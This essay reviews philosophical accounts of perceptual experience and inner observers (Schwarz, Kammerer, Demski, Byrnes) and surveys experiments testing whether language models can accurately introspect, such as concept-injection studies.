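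Schwarz approaches the problem by designing a robot. Its light sensors send the same signal for a red cube under white light as for a white cube under red light, so the robot can't tell from the signal alone what is out there. A designer could attach fixed probabilities to each signal, but then every new signal would erase what the robot had learned before. A better design gives the robot beliefs about how likely each signal is in each situation and lets it revise those beliefs. The robot then updates on the signal itself, with complete certainty.

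The robot doesn't need to know anything about electrical signals to do this. Its designer can add tags, "A", "B", "C" and so on, and arrange for each signal to make the robot certain of one tag. Schwarz calls these tags *imaginary propositions*, by analogy with imaginary numbers. They serve only to help update the robot's beliefs about the world, and don't describe the world themselves.

Suppose the robot thinks a cloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue. It expects tag A with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green, and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When tag A arrives, the probability of green rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the other two colours fall to 1/4 each. The robot is now certain of the tag but still unsure of the cloth's colour. If it looks again from the same place, it already expects tag A, so seeing the tag again barely changes its beliefs about the colour, which solves the problem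 of the repeated glance.

As a side effect, the robot would seem to itself to know, directly and for certain, a special kind of fact that no amount of physics could settle. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, suggests that human brains process their input in a similar way, and that this is why experience seems to have non-physical properties. He thinks there are no such properties, but that people who say they are in pain are still right.

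The account holds up fairly well against Demski's regress. The tags aren't descriptions of the retina or of V1, so it makes no sense to object that the robot has only an imperfect view of them, and nothing inside the robot looks at a tag. Schwarz still draws a boundary after a good deal of visual processing, where the results enter the general world model. Demski could object that real brains are noisy beyond that point too, but the model is an idealisation, and nobody could run the full calculation in practice.

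Bare tags have no content, so they can't explain why A looks darker than B in the checker shadow illusion. Schwarz suggests an explanation for a similar case, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The visual system may first settle on a single best guess about the scene without consulting everything the person knows, and then pass that guess on as input. The person can disbelieve the guess without changing it. This is close to what Demski was looking for, though Schwarz offers it only as speculation.

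### Whether people have this certainty

Kammerer (2021), in *Certainty and Our Sense of Acquaintance with Experiences*, doubts that people are certain of their experiences. In one of his examples, a blindfolded student is told that a razor is about to cut his throat. When an icicle touches him instead, he mistakes the cold for pain and screams, then realises his mistake. Many people also believe that they see colour and detail across their whole field of vision, and are easily persuaded that they don't. Some philosophers, known as illusionists, even deny that anyone has felt experiences. None of this should happen if people were 100% certain of their experiences. Claiming only 99.99% certainty wouldn't explain why experience seems mysterious, because people are about that sure that they have two hands, and they don't find their hands mysterious.

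Schwarz's blog post *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty* replies that the student misclassified his experience. Someone can know exactly what gnocchi are and still be unsure whether they count as pasta. Schwarz means the kind of certainty that lets a person at a desk rule out that they are having an ordinary day's skiing. The illusionists reject a theory about experience, and the tags don't include a theory.

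Demski concedes that people only roughly resemble the ideal agent. He says it isn't obvious that they can rule out feeling very slightly warmer than they do, and that a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated might be unsure what the other half is experiencing.

Kammerer's second objection is that certainty wouldn't explain why experiences seem directly present to us. We are certain that 1 + 1 = 2, but the numbers don't seem directly present. Schwarz agrees that certainty isn't enough, and adds that in his model it comes directly from the senses, without any reasoning. Kammerer replied in the comments that this directness then seems to be the whole explanation, and that high confidence would serve just as well as certainty. Schwarz still thought that certainty helped explain why experiences seem fully revealed to us, but the two didn't settle how.

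The reply about classification is convincing, but it leaves very little for anyone to be certain of. "That hurts" and "A looks darker than B" both classify an experience, and the student was wrong about the first. So even if Schwarz is right that perception makes people certain of something, they can't put it into words, and anything they say about how things look could be mistaken.

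## Why minds report an inner observer, and whether language models can report on themselves

People can be wrong about how things look to them, but something in the brain still causes their reports. One commenter on Demski's post pointed out that Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* starts from this fact. Dennett's method, heterophenomenology, treats sincere remarks such as "B appears brighter than A" as data. The theorist looks for a model of the mind that would produce those remarks, without assuming they are true. The commenter thought that no model with a homunculus would fit the data, and that a better one would have several faculties with access to different information at different times.

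The method suits the checker shadow illusion, where a person can sincerely say both "I know the squares match" and "A looks darker". Two other commenters tried to explain what in the mind produces each remark.

### Why knowing doesn't change seeing

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain algorithms and AI safety, based his proposal on the global workspace. Suppose someone says they are hammering a nail into a wall and asks you whether the nail is horizontal or vertical. You probably picture the scene to find the answer. Byrnes thinks the workspace queries the visual system in much the same way when you look at a real scene, and that the word "I" mostly refers to what goes on in the workspace.

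Over a lifetime, the workspace learns a routine for querying the visual system about which of two things is darker. For squares A and B, this routine gives the wrong answer. The workspace can get the right answer another way, such as when the person hears that someone measured the squares, but it can't use that answer to rewire the visual system. The visual system learns by reducing its own prediction errors, and Byrnes thinks it mostly stops learning at a young age. When Demski briefly sees the squares as equal, his workspace may have found a very contrived query that gets around the shadow correction.

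In this proposal, the workspace queries the visual system by imposing an assumption, such as "there's definitely a vertical line here", and the visual system works out the rest. Demski asked why a query should be an overconfident false belief. Byrnes answered that imagining a scene probably uses the same machinery as seeing one, because a brain is unlikely to keep two synchronised copies of its knowledge of how things look. A supposition therefore has to go where beliefs about the scene normally go. Something must stop input from the eyes from overriding it, but Byrnes didn't know what. He later corrected part of this answer, saying that imagination doesn't involve the early stages of vision.

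Demski also wondered how the workspace could access fine detail if the higher levels of the visual system throw it away. Byrnes replied that the brain isn't a strict hierarchy and that attention picks out one object at a time. If you watch confetti fall on a stage, your early visual areas fail to predict each piece, but you don't notice these errors as long as "there's confetti" stays true. Demski suspected something else was needed, perhaps a way for the brain to make a small detail the centre of the scene, as grammar makes one word the head of a phrase.

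Byrnes's proposal fills a gap in the Bayesian account, which didn't explain why a correction fails to reach the visual estimate. It also avoids the worst form of the homunculus fallacy, because a workspace that sends queries and acts on the answers doesn't need to see. But getting the answer "darker" is not the same as A *looking* darker, since you can retrieve a phone number from memory without the number looking like anything.

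The other commenter distinguished "credences" from "assertions". Credences respond to what a person perceives and feel like the way the world is. Assertions are things people learn to say, and are more like moves in a game than beliefs. On this view, your credence is that a shadow falls across a board of pale and dark squares, while "A and B are the same shade" is an assertion you have learned to endorse. The commenter compared credences to a language model's internal states and assertions to its text. Training makes the internal states good at prediction, but it makes the text resemble what people write, so nobody should take the text at face value.

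Demski replied that assertions can be "smarter" than credences because they are better at sharp distinctions and logical reasoning, and the commenter agreed. The correction matters here because the assertion is the accurate one. If only credences counted as real beliefs, someone who had measured both squares wouldn't believe the measurement.

### A brain that predicts its own thoughts

Byrnes later gave a fuller account in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a series of eight posts from 2024 with revisions in 2026. In it, Byrnes tries to explain in physical terms why people describe their minds as they do, and leaves the true nature of consciousness to philosophers.

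The account starts with a brain that learns to predict its inputs. A baby who often sees cars forms a concept of a car, then learns when to expect one, such as when looking at a street. If the baby only watched, everything that brought cars to mind would be outside its head. But people also think about cars because they want to go for a drive or feel anxious about driving. So to predict when it will next think of cars, a brain has to model its own wishes and worries. It builds this self-model with the same learning process it uses for cars and streets.

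The self-model also has to reflect that people can't think about everything at once. You can't read health insurance documents and ponder the meaning of life at the same moment, though you can switch quickly between them. Byrnes proposes that the self-model represents this limit as a container called "awareness", which can hold any thought but only one at a time. "Apple" and "an apple is in my awareness" are then different thoughts, because the first is about a fruit and the second is about what your brain is doing. To have the second thought, you have to stop thinking about just the apple.

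Byrnes considers the container a fairly accurate model of the brain, except over fractions of a second. Suppose someone takes 0.4 seconds to say "smile", and your brain needs 0.3 seconds to settle on the word. Afterwards you remember hearing "sm" at the start, although your brain hadn't yet made sense of the sound then. The self-model merges two histories, what your brain was doing at each moment and what it later concluded about the sound, into a single stream of experience. Byrnes concludes that nobody can say what you were *really* experiencing after a tenth of a second, because the question assumes there was only one history.

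The third post, *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, explains why people also believe that something inside them makes decisions. Children learn that other people are unpredictable in detail but predictable in their goals. For example, you can guess that someone will drink their coffee without foreseeing exactly how they will reach for the mug. Children find the same pattern in their own minds, where plans come as a surprise but serve a familiar goal. To explain this, they form a self-model with an inner agent that wants the goal and causes the plan.

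Byrnes argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to this agent. Most of his readers will feel that the agent is in their heads, but the Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind in the chest, which is evidence against the idea that people simply feel where their brains are.

Byrnes originally called this inner agent "the homunculus", borrowing the word from Dennett. In January 2026 he renamed it the "Active Self", partly because Dennett had mainly described the homunculus as passive. Demski's little person is mostly passive too, watching what the brain projects onto a screen. This makes it closer to the "awareness" concept, which holds thoughts but doesn't cause them, than to the Active Self. The match is imperfect because awareness only contains thoughts, while Demski's little person watches the screen and can believe or disbelieve what is on it. The familiar observer in the head may be a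 blend of awareness and the Active Self. Byrnes thinks the two are closely linked, since the Active Self seems both to put things into awareness and to act on what it finds there.

### What people experience, and what the account leaves out

Byrnes and Demski disagree about what people experience. Byrnes thinks they experience the brain's current model of the scene. One of his examples is an animated silhouette of a dancer that can appear to spin either clockwise or anticlockwise. The screen shows only a flat, changing pattern, so neither experience is accurate. Demski's realist view is that people observe the pattern itself and misperceive it as something spinning.

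Part of this dispute is about words, since Byrnes agrees that a person's model of a sock usually matches the sock quite well. But his version has a weakness, because it is hard to see what report could count against it. If someone insists that they also experience the patches of light and dark, Byrnes answers that the patches must be in their active model too.

One reader of the series objected that Byrnes had explained only the coarse function of awareness, roughly that the brain processes one thing at a time and people can report what it is. The reader thought the hard part was explaining why people claim to see continuous images, with shape and depth, that can be beautiful or ugly. People with blindsight, for example, say they can't see, yet they can still use some visual information. A theory has to explain why the same kind of information leads one person to report an image and another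 a vague hunch.

Byrnes replied that the information is in different parts of the cortex. These parts store different things and vary in their connections to memory, emotion and motivation, so people describe their contents differently. A blindsight patient who reports sensing motion on the left without seeing anything may be describing their own cortex correctly. Byrnes also suggested that people overestimate how much detail they see because whatever they attend to appears in full detail. They assume the detail was there all along, just as someone might think the fridge light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

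The reader accepted that an explanation of this kind might work, but said that Byrnes hadn't yet provided it. People soon admit that the edges of their vision are blurry, but most stubbornly deny that the continuous image is missing. The reader is right, because Byrnes gives a plausible reason why people talk about sights and hunches differently, but doesn't explain why they describe sights the way they do.

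Of the three tests implied in Demski's post, the account does best at avoiding a hidden observer. Nothing has to watch the container, and the Active Self is only a concept, which Byrnes says is about as important to the brain's basic algorithms as the concept "Taylor Swift". The account also has a place for experience, because "A looks darker to me" can be a true statement about which model is active, though it leaves out the detail that the reader wanted. Byrnes applies the account to many examples, including illusions, trance, hearing voices, and smoking a cigarette while trying to quit. It covers so many cases partly because it is flexible, which also makes it hard to refute.

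### Testing whether a language model notices its own state

Byrnes's work also suggests a way to approach Demski's question about honest machines. When someone looks at their watch to tell you its colour, the watch is one of the causes of their answer. Similarly, a report about an internal state should have that state among its causes.

Researchers can't easily tell from conversation whether a language model is reporting on its own internal states, because models learn from human writing full of people describing their inner lives. A model can write "I feel anxious" without examining anything. Researchers therefore need to separate text that only sounds introspective from reports that depend on the state they describe. Whether the model experiences anything in either case is a separate question.

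*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this dependence by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A successful answer had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words.

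Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. None of Anthropic's publicly released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. Some experimental versions with different training raised many false alarms. Models not yet trained to be assistants succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms.

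After an injection of "ocean", one failed answer contained a denial of any injected thought, followed by "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected state clearly affected the text, but the report about it was wrong. Even successful answers included details that Lindsey couldn't check, such as a comparison to a light coming on in a dark room, so a single answer can combine an accurate report with invention.

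*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a replication with 821 concepts in two openly available models, Qwen and Llama. Both models often detected injections. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama raised none in 50, though so few trials could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the models often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. They seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it.

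Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even this may not be introspection. In their tests, models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the text they were reading. A general ability to detect anything unusual would explain this, without the model representing its own thoughts as thoughts. A separate experiment by Lindsey provides some evidence on the other side. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while models read a sentence, and all of them did much better than chance at both naming the concept and copying out the sentence. Together, the results suggest that some models can separate thoughts from text in some settings, but not reliably.

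*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looks for the internal parts that produce these reports. The open model Gemma-3-12B correctly identified the position of an injection 84% of the time on a set of concepts it handled well. Removing the contribution of the five most important parts cut this to 13%. The same step reduced Llama's score only from 69% to 57%, so models seem to differ in how much they rely on a few parts.

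### Testing ordinary self-knowledge

Models don't normally have concepts injected into them, but they constantly estimate how likely text is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models can report on this ordinary process. They measured the probabilities a model gave to two similar sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and separately asked the model which was better English. If the model can introspect, its answers should reflect its own probabilities.

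Some agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities would be unsurprising, because both reflect facts about English. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage across 21 open models. In the grammar test, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second test, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words that had no correct continuation.

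*Looking Inward* (2024) had reported that models do have privileged access to facts about themselves. After training on the task, models predicted their own responses to hypothetical prompts better than other models could. Song and colleagues suggest that differences between the models might explain this result. They also acknowledge that larger, closed models might pass the test in their study.

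Their result is compatible with Lindsey's, since a person can notice a sudden ringing in their ears and still have no idea how they recognise a grammatical sentence. But it does show that success with injected concepts is poor evidence that a model can report on its everyday processing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives another example involving temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. It reports that a different model reading the same text can estimate the first model's temperature just as accurately, so the first model gains nothing by reflecting on itself.

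Training can improve self-reports, but accurate reports may still have the wrong cause. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) warns that ordinary training on examples can produce a "causal bypass", in which the report doesn't depend on the internal state it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Models were trained to have certain preferences, then asked about them in a separate conversation. Accurate self-reports appeared much later in training than the preferences did. There was also evidence that the reports and the learned behaviour shared an internal cause, which honest reports would require.

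### Reports and experience

These experiments can expose text that only sounds introspective, and they show that some reports depend on internal states. They don't show whether models have experiences, which Lindsey explicitly leaves open. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that scientists can treat people's reports as evidence of experience because much other evidence about behaviour, brains and development supports them. A language model's report lacks the same support.

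Under the scoring rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that answers "I do not have thoughts or mental states" gets no credit for detecting an injection. That makes sense in a test of detection, but a model that had no experience could give this answer honestly and score zero.

*Looking Inward* expresses hope that introspection could help create honest models that accurately report their beliefs, world models, dispositions and goals. Researchers can test all of these reports by checking what causes them. Demski asked about subjective experience, which isn't on that list. Even if a model always noticed when researchers injected the concept "ocean", that wouldn't show how anything looks to the model. A test closer to Demski's question would use a model that knows two squares are the same shade but still represents one as darker. Researchers would check whether each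 state causes the model's report of it.
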